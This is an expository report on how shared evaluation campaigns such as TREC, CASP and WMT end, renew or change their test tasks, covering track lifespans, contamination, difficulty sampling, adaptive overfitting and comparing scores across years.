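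Progress over many years is harder to measure when tasks are replaced frequently. TREC's questions changed every year, so a score of 0.30 in one year could be a better result than 0.35 in another. To compare results across years, Armstrong and colleagues ran five publicly available search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005. If the field had advanced, the original TREC entries from later years should have compared better with these unchanged systems than the earlier entries did, but they did not. The comparison was possible because TREC had kept setting much the same kind of search problem for over a decade.

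Without such a comparison, experts can miss a lack of progress for a long time. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues surveyed 108 conference papers from 1998 to 2008 that reported results on TREC collections. Many claimed significant improvements, but scores on the ad hoc tasks showed no upward trend. Only three papers beat the best original automatic entries on any of these collections. Researchers had usually compared their new methods with weak baselines, and reviewers had accepted this. Nearly ten years later, Lin (2018) described the same habit of choosing convenient comparisons.

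TREC's rules allow a long series, since coordinators can present an edition as one step in a plan. The ad hoc task ended this way in 1999, with an edition that TREC described as the last of a three-year effort to build a single collection with 150 topics. A long series is harder to defend under SemEval's rules, because a proposal to repeat the same task on new data, so that scores can be compared across years, offers little of the novelty that reviewers look for. Participants sometimes want an old task back, and in 2025 CLEF's lab on simplifying scientific text reran some of its 2024 tasks "by popular request".

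A committee that prefers new tasks can also drop an old one too early. In Ott and colleagues' data, some benchmarks' scores stayed flat and later jumped. A committee looking at the flat stretch might have replaced the test just before it became informative again.

Organisers under pressure to offer something new can add parts to a task instead of replacing old ones. SemEval discourages proposers from repeating a task with new subtasks added, because the subtasks pile up. CLEF wants a strong justification for any lab with more than three tasks, to avoid what it calls "useless fragmentation". These warnings suggest that both campaigns have had this problem. Extra subtasks also matter for the scores, because they can split the same participants into smaller groups and leave fewer systems to compare.

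There is also a conflict of interest, because the people who argue for continuing a task usually built it and may have papers, software and a reputation tied to it. They choose which lessons to report and how to describe the changes. TREC lists a strong advocate as a condition of acceptance, and none of TREC, SemEval and CLEF asks for a statement from participants or from people who use the data. But the organisers also know the task's faults better than any outsider, and as volunteers they have their own reasons to stop. A committee could still use their knowledge and reduce the conflict by asking one or two former participants for a short independent assessment.

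### Benchmarks that nobody has to end

No one decides each year whether to keep a static benchmark. It stays in use until enough people stop reporting it, and San Joaquin and colleagues give several reasons why this may happen slowly. Some benchmarks have no active developers left to withdraw them. Developers who remain may want to protect their earlier work, and AI companies have little reason to give up a test on which their models do well. Changing a benchmark also breaks the continuity of its leaderboard and makes old claims harder to defend. No regulation requires anyone to check whether a benchmark is still valid.

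Test collections also stay in use after a campaign ends the task they were built for. TREC stopped running its ad hoc task after 1999, but Armstrong and colleagues found researchers still publishing results on the old collections in 2008, many of which scored below the median of the original entries. The programme committee could end the task but could not control who kept using the data. Reapplication therefore limits how long a campaign works on a stale test, but has much less influence on how long other people rely on it.

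San Joaquin and colleagues propose that outsiders such as government agencies or industry bodies should be able to declare a benchmark obsolete, in whole or in part. The outside body would assess the benchmark, publish a report that gives its reasons and names any suitable replacement, and notify the main users. Developers could appeal to independent experts. For example, they suggest that the European Union's AI Office keep a list of obsolete tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Companies that sell models in the EU would then have to update their published results by a set date.

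Their criteria address the condition of a test more directly than TREC's or CLEF's selection rules do, but it is difficult to get someone to apply them. A campaign committee has to decide every year because it has a programme to fill. An outside body would need a mandate, money and staff to review tests that other people built. It would also have to choose which benchmarks to examine first, whereas task organisers in a campaign must come forward themselves if they want to continue.

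## How long tasks last and why they end

A typical TREC track runs for three editions, and only five tracks have reached eight. Organisers seldom publish a reason for ending a track, so the evidence for why tracks end comes mostly from participation figures, what ran next on the same subject, and the few cases where somebody explained the decision.

### Counting TREC's tracks

Soboroff and Awad list every track since 1992 and the number of groups that submitted runs to it each year. Each yearly figure therefore represents one edition of a track. By that count, 61 tracks had ended before 2025, after a median of three editions.

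| Editions | Tracks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | CENTRE (reproducing earlier results) |
| 2 | 14 | Video, Podcast |
| 3 | 20 | Spam, Novelty |
| 4 | 8 | News, Enterprise |
| 5 | 6 | Genomics, Deep Learning |
| 6 | 3 | Routing, Cross-language, Legal |
| 8 or more | 5 | Ad Hoc and Filtering (8 each), Interactive (9), Question Answering and Web (12 each) |

This count treats each name as a separate track. A track that moved to another campaign or came back under a new name counts as ended, and the count excludes tracks still running. Six of the ten tracks from 2025 did not return in 2026, and adding them leaves the median at three. The source has a few errors, such as a missing year for the track on assessing news articles, but they are too small to change the result. NIST's index pages for the *Deep Learning Track*, *Session Track*, *Tasks Track*, *Relevance Feedback Track* and *News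 Track* give the same numbers of editions.

Two of the longest rows are less continuous than they look. NIST's index page *Web Track* lists six editions from 1999 to 2004 and six more from 2009 to 2014. The question-answering row probably combines nine editions of the original track with three of LiveQA, in which systems answered questions from the website Yahoo Answers in real time. LiveQA ran from 2015 to 2017, according to NIST's slides *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC)*.

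Subjects last longer than track names. A chart in the same slides puts the Genomics, Medical, Clinical and Precision Medicine tracks on one line. None of them had more than five editions, but together they had 14. The chart also groups Ad Hoc with the later Robust, Core and Deep Learning tracks, for a total of 18 editions of broadly the same kind of search. How long a "task" lasts depends on how much it can change and still count as the same task. This affects the median less than the extremes. The median stays at three even when tracks that organisers have described as continuations are merged with the tracks they continued.

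Of the 42 TREC tracks that reached a third edition, 20 ended there. Of the 22 that continued, 8 ended after their fourth edition, and 6 of the remaining 14 ended after their fifth. Lasting longer does not seem to make a TREC track much more secure, whereas at CLEF nearly every lab returns.

TREC tracks are short-lived partly by design. Soboroff and Awad describe tracks as incubators for new research areas and say that the first edition often defines what the problem really is. A track may also finish its test collection in a few editions, so an early end does not by itself mean that the test had become stale.

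### Why tracks end

The ad hoc task, which TREC last ran in 1999, is the most likely example of a task that ended because results had levelled off. Turnout had more than doubled since 1992, so it did not end for lack of interest. NIST's *A Brief History of TREC* records the decision without giving a reason. Armstrong and colleagues found that systems did not improve overall from 1994 to 2005, which fits a plateau, but they published this ten years after the task ended. The organisers had also just completed the 150-topic collection they had set out to build, and either that or a plateau would have been reason enough to end the task.

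Other tracks left TREC and continued elsewhere. The video track grew from 12 groups to 19 over two editions, then became a separate campaign, TRECVID. Cross-language search moved to CLEF, which began in 2000, but TREC's own cross-language row has six entries starting in 1997, so TREC kept a track on the subject for three more editions.

TRECVID has since folded back into TREC, where its Ad-hoc Video Search task has appeared in only two editions. In this task, systems look for video clips that match a sentence. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* traces the task's data back to 2016, so the task had been running for about ten years when it was no longer on TREC's list in 2026.

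Conversational search ran at TREC for four editions as the Conversational Assistance Track (CAsT) and then for three as the Interactive Knowledge Assistance Track (iKAT). The coordinators renamed it because they wanted conversations that could branch in several directions and depend on who the user was. iKAT last ran at TREC in 2025, but its organizers invited teams to a 2026 edition at a workshop in Melbourne, where systems would converse with a simulated user. Someone who looked only at TREC's list would wrongly conclude that the task had ended.

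A successor track does not always bring participants back. CAsT had fallen from 21 groups to 10 by its last edition, and its successor, iKAT, drew eight in each of its three years at TREC. NeuCLIR, a track on cross-language search, had fallen from 12 groups to six. Its successor, RAGTIME, which asks systems to write reports with citations from news in several languages, drew 20 groups in 2025. RAGTIME kept multilingual search as a supporting task, so the most likely attraction was the writing, which has made several recent tracks popular.

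#### When the task no longer fits its use

The Web track shows how a task can lose its purpose while its scores are still sound. In *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks*, Hawking and Craswell (2004), two of the people behind the track, trace it to a November 1995 proposal to help TREC keep pace with growing text collections. The early editions tested whether systems could handle very large amounts of text. In 1999 the organisers turned to how people search the web, and asked whether the links between pages helped a system find relevant documents.

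Links did not seem to help. Of the 44 runs in that year's smaller web task, 20 used links, and most of those scored about the same as or slightly worse than comparable runs without them. This puzzled many people, because Google used links and its results were good.

At a meeting in April 2000, search-engine specialists, including Google's Larry Page, offered an explanation. TREC's task assumed that a user wanted to read a range of documents on a topic, but most web searches were not like that. Someone who typed "Microsoft" probably wanted the company's front page, not any of the other 40 million or so pages that mentioned it. The organisers responded by adding new tasks. In 2001 they asked systems to find an organisation's home page, and the text of links pointing to a page proved very useful.

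New questions of the same kind would not have revealed this fault. The track's coordinators could fix it because they met the critics and had another edition to plan. But they lost some continuity in doing so, since they tried five kinds of search in seven years.

#### Turnout and money

NIST requires a track to have enough interested researchers, and some tracks drew few groups. CENTRE had one participating group in its only edition. The Tasks track went from five groups to four and then two, and OpenSearch went from nine to three. The Interactive track had six groups in its last independent edition, then became part of the Web track in 2003, where only two groups took part. Low turnout is probably one reason these tracks ended, though Soboroff and Awad give no reasons.

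But falling turnout cannot explain most endings. Among the 56 tracks that ended before 2025 after two or more editions, 28 had fewer groups in their last edition than in their first, 20 had more, and eight had the same number. Only 16 of the 56 had lost at least half their groups. Small tracks can also survive for a while, as product search did for three editions with four or five groups.

The role of money in ending tasks is harder to trace. Soboroff and Awad do not attribute any ending to a lack of money, but they describe judging for the newer tracks as labour-intensive. In RAGTIME, assessors judge each topic separately in several languages, which roughly triples the work. A shortage of money may first reduce the number of judged questions, as it may have in the 2025 RAG track, and only later lead to a task being cancelled. It can also discourage coordinators from applying, which leaves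 no record.

### CASP after AlphaFold

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is the clearest case of a campaign whose participants largely solved its central problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, CASP has tested how well computers can predict the shape from the amino acid sequence.

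#### Predicting structures that nobody has published

CASP gets its test questions from laboratories that are about to determine a protein structure. In the latest round, described in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026), laboratories tell the organisers which structures they expect to finish, and the organisers release the amino-acid sequences but not the structures. Teams then submit predicted structures, called models. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental results as those results arrive. Assessors may not compete in the category they assess.

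The laboratories must keep their results out of papers, preprints, conference materials and public databases until the prediction period ends. In return, CASP invites them to co-author papers in a special journal issue. Over sixteen rounds they supplied about 1,300 test structures, which CASP calls targets.

This gives CASP strong protection against contamination. In some cases even the laboratory does not yet know the structure when CASP releases the target. However, the structure of a closely related protein may already be public, and a system can use it as a template. High scores on such targets are weaker evidence of how well the system would do on unfamiliar proteins.

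#### The 2020 result

For single proteins, a common measure is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids whose predicted positions fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom.

In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold2, a deep-learning system trained on known structures. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) shows that the median of the best scores that year exceeded 90. The scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 in between.

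Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, argue that this plateau arose because most predictions were already as close to the experimental structures as experimental uncertainty allowed, not because the methods had stalled. The number of poor predictions kept falling while the best scores stayed flat, which supports their explanation. So does the fact that in 2024 an assessor used the predictions to suggest possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. Once predictions are good enough to correct the experimental structures, scoring them against those structures reveals little more about the methods.

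But the average included some weaker results. In 2024, CASP scored 54 proteins or parts of proteins in this category. The best prediction scored below 90 for 21 of them, and 18 of those came from targets of at least 500 amino acids.

#### What CASP did next

CASP kept going by moving towards problems that AlphaFold had not solved. In 2022 it piloted three new areas: RNA structures, proteins bound to small molecules such as drugs, and molecules that switch between several shapes. It already had a category for complexes, in which several protein chains fit together. Complexes became much easier to predict in 2022, when teams adapted AlphaFold to them.

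The 2024 round was large, with 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions on 101 targets. Its results shaped the categories for 2026.

| Problem | Result in 2024 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Most predictions about as accurate as experiments allow | Only difficult kinds, such as very large proteins |
| Protein complexes | Large gains since 2020, probably still short of experiments | Only difficult kinds |
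| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | Among the hardest complexes | A category of their own |
| RNA and DNA | Deep learning no better than older methods; both poor without a template | More targets with no known relatives |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | Good on fairly easy targets, with many large errors | Continue, with a wider range of targets |
| Molecules with several shapes | Partial success on 5 of 10 targets | Expand |
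| Estimates of a model's accuracy | Outside methods did worse than AlphaFold2's own estimates on single proteins | Drop outside methods for single proteins |

The last row shows a rare case of a task retired for a documented reason. In 2024, outside programs tried to pick the most accurate of about 8,040 models of each protein. The best programs typically chose a model that scored about 0.05 lower than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing by AlphaFold2's built-in estimates gave a model only about 0.02 lower. Earlier rounds had shown a similar pattern, and CASP ended this part of the task but kept it for complexes, where the built-in estimates were less reliable.

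Whether a problem counts as solved can depend on who will use the answer. For drug-like molecules, computational researchers usually accept an error of up to 2.5 ångströms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would want an error closer to 1 ångström. AlphaFold3's median error was just over 1 ångström, so only about half of its predictions met the stricter standard. The targets were also fairly easy, because similar structures were already public.

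Predictions of protein complexes are also good on average but poor on the hardest targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classifies more than 30% of the 2024 targets as highly challenging, especially those with antibodies. Each group predicted only about a quarter of these targets correctly.

#### The cost of choosing hard targets

For 2026, the organisers advised laboratories that a structure AlphaFold3 can model well is probably not hard enough for CASP. Selecting harder targets keeps the test informative but makes scores difficult to compare between rounds, because a fall in the average may be due entirely to the harder targets.

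Selecting targets that an existing system gets wrong can also distort comparisons within a round. Suppose systems A and B each predict 80 of 100 proteins correctly and make their mistakes independently. If the organisers keep only the 20 that A got wrong, A scores zero and B can expect to get 16 right. B looks far better, although the two are equally good on the full set. CASP's advice is looser, but it still puts AlphaFold3 and systems that share its weaknesses at a disadvantage.

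In 2024 CASP's organisers partly addressed this problem by comparing the entrants with public servers running AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3, much as Armstrong and colleagues used unchanged search systems to compare years of TREC. This works best when nobody has chosen the targets based on how one of those systems performs. Including a small random sample of ordinary proteins in each round would keep the series comparable, but it would use some targets on questions that most teams can answer.

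Hard targets are also scarce. CASP says its narrower focus has made good sets of targets harder to get, and it depends entirely on laboratories that happen to be working on the right structures. In 2024 it tried to find a larger and more representative set of molecules that each take several shapes, and only partly succeeded.

#### Funding and the 2026 round

CASP has relied on funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists an award of $638,990 to the University of California, Davis, for fiscal year 2023. The project period ended on 31 May 2025, but CASP's website still names an NIH institute as its sponsor, and the seventeenth round went ahead in 2026. The award would not have covered the laboratory work behind the targets, which 56 groups in 15 countries supplied in 2024.

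The 2026 prediction season closed on 11 September, and the participants met in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and picks the best candidate. The rankings do not show how closely its antibody predictions matched the experimental results.

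DeepMind, by contrast, broke up its AlphaFold team in 2026, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told the magazine he was not surprised, because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had succeeded. Moult also listed problems that remain open, such as how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them. These gave the organisers good reason to continue, even though a developer could reasonably leave once the original task was done.

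### Campaigns that stopped while their data stayed in use

Two computer-vision campaigns stopped, but researchers went on training systems on their images and reporting scores for years. This outcome differs from both of CASP's routes. In PASCAL VOC, which ran every year from 2005 to 2012, systems had to find and label everyday things such as cars, dogs and chairs in photographs. The ImageNet challenge ran from 2010 to 2017 on a much larger set of images. In its best-known task, a system had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories the main object in a picture belonged to.

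On ImageNet's five-guess task, the winning team's error rate fell from about 28% in 2010 to a little over 2% in 2017, which left little for another edition to measure. PASCAL VOC ended in 2012, the year its lead organiser, Mark Everingham, died, so its end is little evidence that the test was no longer useful. Its data remained informative after the last workshop, because scores were still far from the ceiling and systems based on neural networks soon improved on them by a wide margin.

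Without new test images each year, both campaigns became static benchmarks, open to adaptive overfitting. Researchers later had to build new ImageNet test sets to find out how much of the progress was real.

### Success, exhaustion or neglect

A task can end because systems have mastered it, because nobody can make further progress on it, or because too few people care about it. Organisers can replace a mastered task with a harder one. When progress has stalled, it may be worth keeping the data available in case a new method appears. A neglected task may need only a new organiser. Many TREC tasks ended instead because the coordinators had finished a planned collection or moved the work elsewhere.

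A task's final scores are useful only if someone knows the highest possible score. CASP estimated this limit in 2024, when teams predicted how water and ions arrange themselves around an RNA molecule. The assessors based the estimate on the agreement between two independent experiments on the same molecule. The predictions scored well below it, so the problem was clearly unsolved. TREC's ad hoc task had no such estimate to show how much improvement was still possible when scores stopped rising.

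Turnout helps show whether a task ended because it was exhausted or because teams neglected it. The ad hoc task was still popular when it ended, which rules out neglect. A fall in turnout is harder to interpret, because teams may leave a task that they find solved, hopeless, too expensive or less fashionable than a neighbouring one. Organisers would learn more by asking teams why they did not return than from turnout alone.

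The best evidence of whether a task ended too early often appears only after the committee has decided to end it. If a new kind of system later makes a large gain on the old data, and the gain also appears on newly written questions, the task ended too early. If the same subject soon returns under another name, the organisers probably retired a particular test while the problem was still open.

Organisers could make these judgments easier by publishing a short closing note with the last overview paper. The note would need to give the reason for stopping, the best score and an estimate of the ceiling, and say whether the data are still fit for new comparisons. CASP explained in only a few sentences why it dropped outside accuracy estimates, and that explanation leaves later researchers in much less doubt than the single line recording the end of TREC's ad hoc task.

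## Changing the test data while keeping the task

A campaign can keep the same task informative for many years if the organisers replace the test items in each edition. WMT, the machine translation campaign, has done this since 2006. In its main task, which used to cover only news, teams translate documents they have not seen. For the 2026 edition, WMT (2026) scheduled the release of the texts for 18 June and the translation deadline for 2 July, which gave teams two weeks to translate them.

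### Where WMT finds its texts

To limit contamination, the organisers look for recent texts with a suitable licence, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They use only texts whose authors wrote them in the source language, because translated prose reads differently and can distort the results. The main sources in 2025 were:

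| Kind of text | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| News | News sites, with only opinion pieces for English | February 2025 |
| Social media | Conversations on Mastodon | March and April 2025 |
| Speech | YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds | Not stated |
| English fiction | Two chapters of an amateur story | April 2025 |
| Japanese fiction | Two short stories | 1938 and 1942 |

The Japanese stories came from a public-domain archive, and the organisers chose them partly because the archive had only recently put them online. However, models could easily have been trained on other copies. Training on a story gives a model less of an advantage than training on its translation, but these texts still offer weaker protection against contamination than a news article from the same spring.

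After each edition, WMT publishes the texts, the translations and the human judgments, and it encourages teams to use them to prepare for the next one. In 2026 a team from the University of Amsterdam used the previous year's judgments to choose the language model that would pick its best translations (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*). The company Cohere tracked its new system on the 2025 test through five stages of training, and the score rose from 71.3% to 81.8% (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026, *North Small Translate*).

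### Choosing harder texts

Recent texts can still be too easy. WMT's annotators mark the errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. In 2024 the best system for each language nearly always scored between 90 and 100, according to Proietti and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*. For 2025 the organisers added a procedure called difficulty sampling:

1. They collected far more text than they needed. For speech, they started with about 2,700 videos in each language.
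2. A model called Sentinel-src-25 read each paragraph and predicted how well systems would translate it. The model sees only the source text. It learned from the scores that people gave to translations in earlier WMT editions.
3. The organisers averaged the predictions for all the paragraphs in a document.
4. They kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality. For speech, they discarded 90% of the candidates.
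5. People read what was left and removed garbled or unsuitable texts. About a third of the remaining speech clips survived.

An earlier version of the model rated "City get a nice easy draw at home" among the hardest sentences. The words are simple, but a translator has to know that City is a football club and that the draw decides its opponent. The single word "Washington" was among the easiest.

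The predictions are only moderately accurate. For each system's translations, Proietti and colleagues compared the predicted order of difficulty with the order of the human scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The previous version of the model scored 0.182, which means it put about 59 of every 100 pairs of texts in the right order, if ties are ignored. Ranking texts by length alone scored 0.121. An estimator that had to give each text one difficulty score for all systems and languages could reach at most 0.224, because a text that is hard for one system or language may be easy for another.

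The model also tends to pick long texts, and its selections may favour some systems over others. Its difficulty estimates matched the errors of one commercial translator, ONLINE-B, unusually well and those of Gemini 1.5 Pro less well than average, although Proietti and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause. A test built this way could be harder for ONLINE-B and easier for Gemini. A bias towards Gemini would matter because a later Gemini model was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged in 2025. The organisers could check for bias by comparing the rankings on the selected texts with those on texts they did not select for difficulty.

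Sentinel-src-25 could also become outdated, because it learned from the mistakes of systems up to 2024. If newer systems fix those mistakes and make different ones, the model will keep choosing texts that used to be hard until someone retrains it.

The 2025 test seems to have been harder. At least one system translated most passages almost perfectly, but even the best system for a language often scored below 90. But the languages, texts and annotators had also changed since 2024, so difficulty sampling may explain only part of the drop.

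Comparing kinds of text within 2025 is no more conclusive. The organisers applied the procedure only to news, speech and social media, because they had too little of the other material. Fiction was the easiest, with the best system scoring higher on it than on anything else in 11 of the 12 English language pairs that had scores for each kind of text. But all the English fiction came from one story, and annotators who count errors may give full marks to a correct but lifeless translation. Speech was hard partly because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. To measure the effect of the sampling, WMT would need to judge translations of randomly chosen texts from the same pool.

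After the translations came in, the organisers narrowed the test again and had annotators judge only the half on which the systems' translations differed most. This makes good use of the annotators' time, since comparing near-identical translations reveals little. It also means the published scores do not measure how well the systems translate ordinary text.

### The 2026 test

The 2026 edition of WMT, held in Budapest at the end of October, used new texts and added instructions to each one, such as to use a formal tone or keep a web page's formatting intact. Ignoring the instructions counted as an error. The organisers also planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, whereas in 2025 they had used automatic scores to choose which systems people would judge.

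New texts are expensive, and WMT has cut back on the human translations that accompany them. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 of the 2026 language pairs, 10 of which had no human translation to compare the systems with. It reports 3,277 documents, but this total counts each source text once for every language teams translated it into. If all 14 pairs with English sources shared their texts, as they did in 2025, there were only about 700 different documents.

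*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, gives scores on the 2026 texts and on FLORES-200, a static test from 2022. Two language models scored the translations from 0 to 100. The FLORES-200 scores cover translation between English and 32 other languages, except Chinese.

| System | FLORES-200 | WMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's previous model (Hy-MT2, 30B) | 92.1 | 73.0 |
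| Tencent's new model (Hy-MT3, 30B) | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 87.1 |

Tencent's new model beats the old one by less than three points on the static test, but by almost 13 on the WMT texts. The three models from other companies are also further apart on the WMT texts, at 2.4 points instead of 0.6. Fresh texts are only one possible reason for the wider gaps. The WMT documents are also longer and come with instructions, and the old Tencent model may not have been built for some of the languages. By November the WMT texts had been public for months, so they were no longer a blind test for every model in the table.

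Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues compared their own system's results on the 2024 and 2026 tests and concluded that the 2024 test was nearly solved for languages with plenty of training data. They disclose that Kocmi helps to organise WMT. Teams had two years to study the 2024 texts, so some of the high scores may come from familiarity with them.

### What new items protect against

Fresh test items protect against contamination, and CASP's unpublished structures protect against it even more strongly. Fresh items also prevent adaptive overfitting, but it is less clear how much of a problem that was.

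#### Rebuilt tests and Kaggle competitions

The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, the image-recognition test that researchers kept using long after its competition ended. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

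Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new images because those images were a little harder, not because of years of tuning on the old ones. If tuning had mostly fitted models to the quirks of the old test, the newest models should have gained little on the new images. Instead, the order of the models hardly changed, and each point of progress on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. When the researchers kept only the images that annotators recognised most reliably, the drop disappeared.

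In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then found a statistical bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones. They estimated that correcting for it left only about 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop unexplained. Even a careful attempt to repeat a test can therefore change its difficulty by more than the effect researchers are looking for.

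Roelofs and colleagues looked for the same problem in over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. During a competition, contestants see their scores on one part of the test data, but their scores on a hidden part decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) found little sign that contestants had overfitted the visible part.

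One likely reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. If twenty variants fail on mostly the same questions, their scores differ less by chance than if their mistakes were independent, so choosing the best one inflates the score less.

#### Limiting what a leaderboard reveals

Overfitting can still be severe if someone deliberately exploits the leaderboard. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the site reports an exact score for every submission. A contestant submits 200 sets of random answers. About half score slightly above 50% by luck. The contestant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 200 sets on each question. The combined answers will get about 64% on this test and about 50% on any new one.

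In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed as a defence a leaderboard that reports a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. In the example, nearly all the random submissions would get the same score, so the contestant could not tell which sets to reverse.

In the worst case, the error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. Under the Ladder, the bound grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n. On a test of 1,000 questions, going from 200 submissions to two million multiplies the first expression by 100 and raises the second by about a fifth. But the Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than the margin.

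A yearly campaign gets much of this protection more simply, by replacing the test.

#### Language models

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on roughly 1,200 new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest showed little or no drop. The models that did worse may have seen GSM8K problems in training, so their lower scores are evidence of contamination as much as of adaptive overfitting.

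Selective reporting can inflate scores even when all the questions are new. On Chatbot Arena, users type in their own questions and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models there in the run-up to Llama 4's release. If 27 versions are equally good and a company publishes only the best result, that result will be about two standard errors too high on average. WMT limits this kind of selection by allowing each team one primary submission for human judging.

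#### What new items leave unchanged

Systems can adapt to a campaign's scoring method even when the test texts are new. In 2025 a Tencent system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in WMT's automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse with human judges. From English to Japanese, for example, it fell from first to between eighth and twelfth. WMT's scoring method had stayed much the same, and the developers had trained the system to do well on automatic scorers closely related to the ones WMT used.

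Old scoring methods can also become less useful as systems improve. Wu and colleagues tested widely used automatic metrics on translations from WMT 2025 and found that the metrics ranked different translations of the same text hardly better than chance. Language models that compared two translations at a time did better, though still not very well.

New texts may also lack the things that systems find hard. *TACTICS* (2026) points out that collecting texts from a chosen field does not guarantee that they contain the features on which systems differ. A month of news, for example, might include few idioms and no legal terms. WMT partly makes up for this with test suites, extra sets of texts from outside researchers that each cover a particular difficulty, such as sports vocabulary or the gender of the speaker.

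### Comparing scores from different years

The main disadvantage of new items, at both WMT and TREC, is that scores from different years are not directly comparable. Suppose the best system scores 0.60 one year, and the next year's best scores 0.65 on a new test. If the earlier system scores only 0.52 on that new test, the later system is better by 0.13 on the same items, although the two winning scores differ by only 0.05.

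| | Last year's test | This year's test |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's best system | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| This year's best system | Not run | 0.65 |

On the new test, the new system scores 0.13 higher than the old system. The published scores show a gain of only 0.05 because the old system scored 0.08 lower on the new test than on the old test. If the old system had scored 0.63 on the new test instead, the real gain would have been 0.02.

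The figure of 0.13 also needs caution. Last year's winner was probably somewhat lucky on last year's test, so part of its fall to 0.52 may come from losing that luck. This year's winner may have been lucky too, which would make the gain look too large. If the organisers chose the new items because older systems failed on them, the comparison will also favour this year's winner. Running several old systems instead of one helps with the first problem, and choosing some items at random helps with the last.

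Cohere tested its 2025 translation model and its new one on the 2026 WMT texts. The older model scored 70.0 and the new one 83.6. This 13.6-point gain is a fairer measure of progress than the difference between scores on two different tests. But a language model did the scoring, and Cohere had used scores from a language model to train the new system, so human judges might have seen a smaller improvement.

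#### Keeping old systems available

An old system can be rerun only if someone still has it. Companies withdraw commercial models or change them without notice, and a research team may no longer have working code. WMT reduces this problem by requiring teams in its "constrained" track, for systems with fewer than 20 billion parameters, to publish their models. Last year's are all available, and the organisers could run two or three of them every year as a fixed point of comparison.

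Old human scores are not enough for comparing old systems with new ones, because different annotators may be more or less strict, and the same annotator may become stricter as translations improve. The new annotators would have to judge the old and new systems' translations together, without knowing which are which. Each old system included uses part of the judging budget and could mean leaving out a new one.

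#### Progress sets

Organisers can also keep some test items, called a progress set, fixed for several editions with the answers hidden, while the rest of the test changes. The video search task that moved from TRECVID to TREC used a progress set from 2022 to 2025. Each year, teams ran their systems on the fixed queries as well as new ones, so NIST could compare systems from several years on the same queries.

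Teams need the queries to run their searches, so a progress set is no longer completely new after the first year. A team could study the queries and adjust its system to them even without knowing the answers. If systems improve much more on the repeated queries than on the new ones, the organisers should suspect that teams have done this.

Pooling can disadvantage newer systems on the repeated queries, but organisers can avoid this by judging results from different years together. A progress set is also small, because every repeated query takes the place of a new one, so it can detect only fairly large changes.

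#### Ten years of CLEF results

Researchers can try to adjust scores afterwards if nobody planned for comparisons. Nicola Ferro and Gianmaria Silvello (2017) did this for ten years of CLEF search tasks in *3.5K Runs, 5K Topics, 3M Assessments and 70M Measures*. They used standardisation, which measures how far a system scores above or below the average for each question.

Suppose systems average 0.60 on an easy question, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.20 on a hard one, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A system that scores 0.70 on the easy question and 0.25 on the hard one is one standard deviation above the average on both, so the two results count equally after standardisation.

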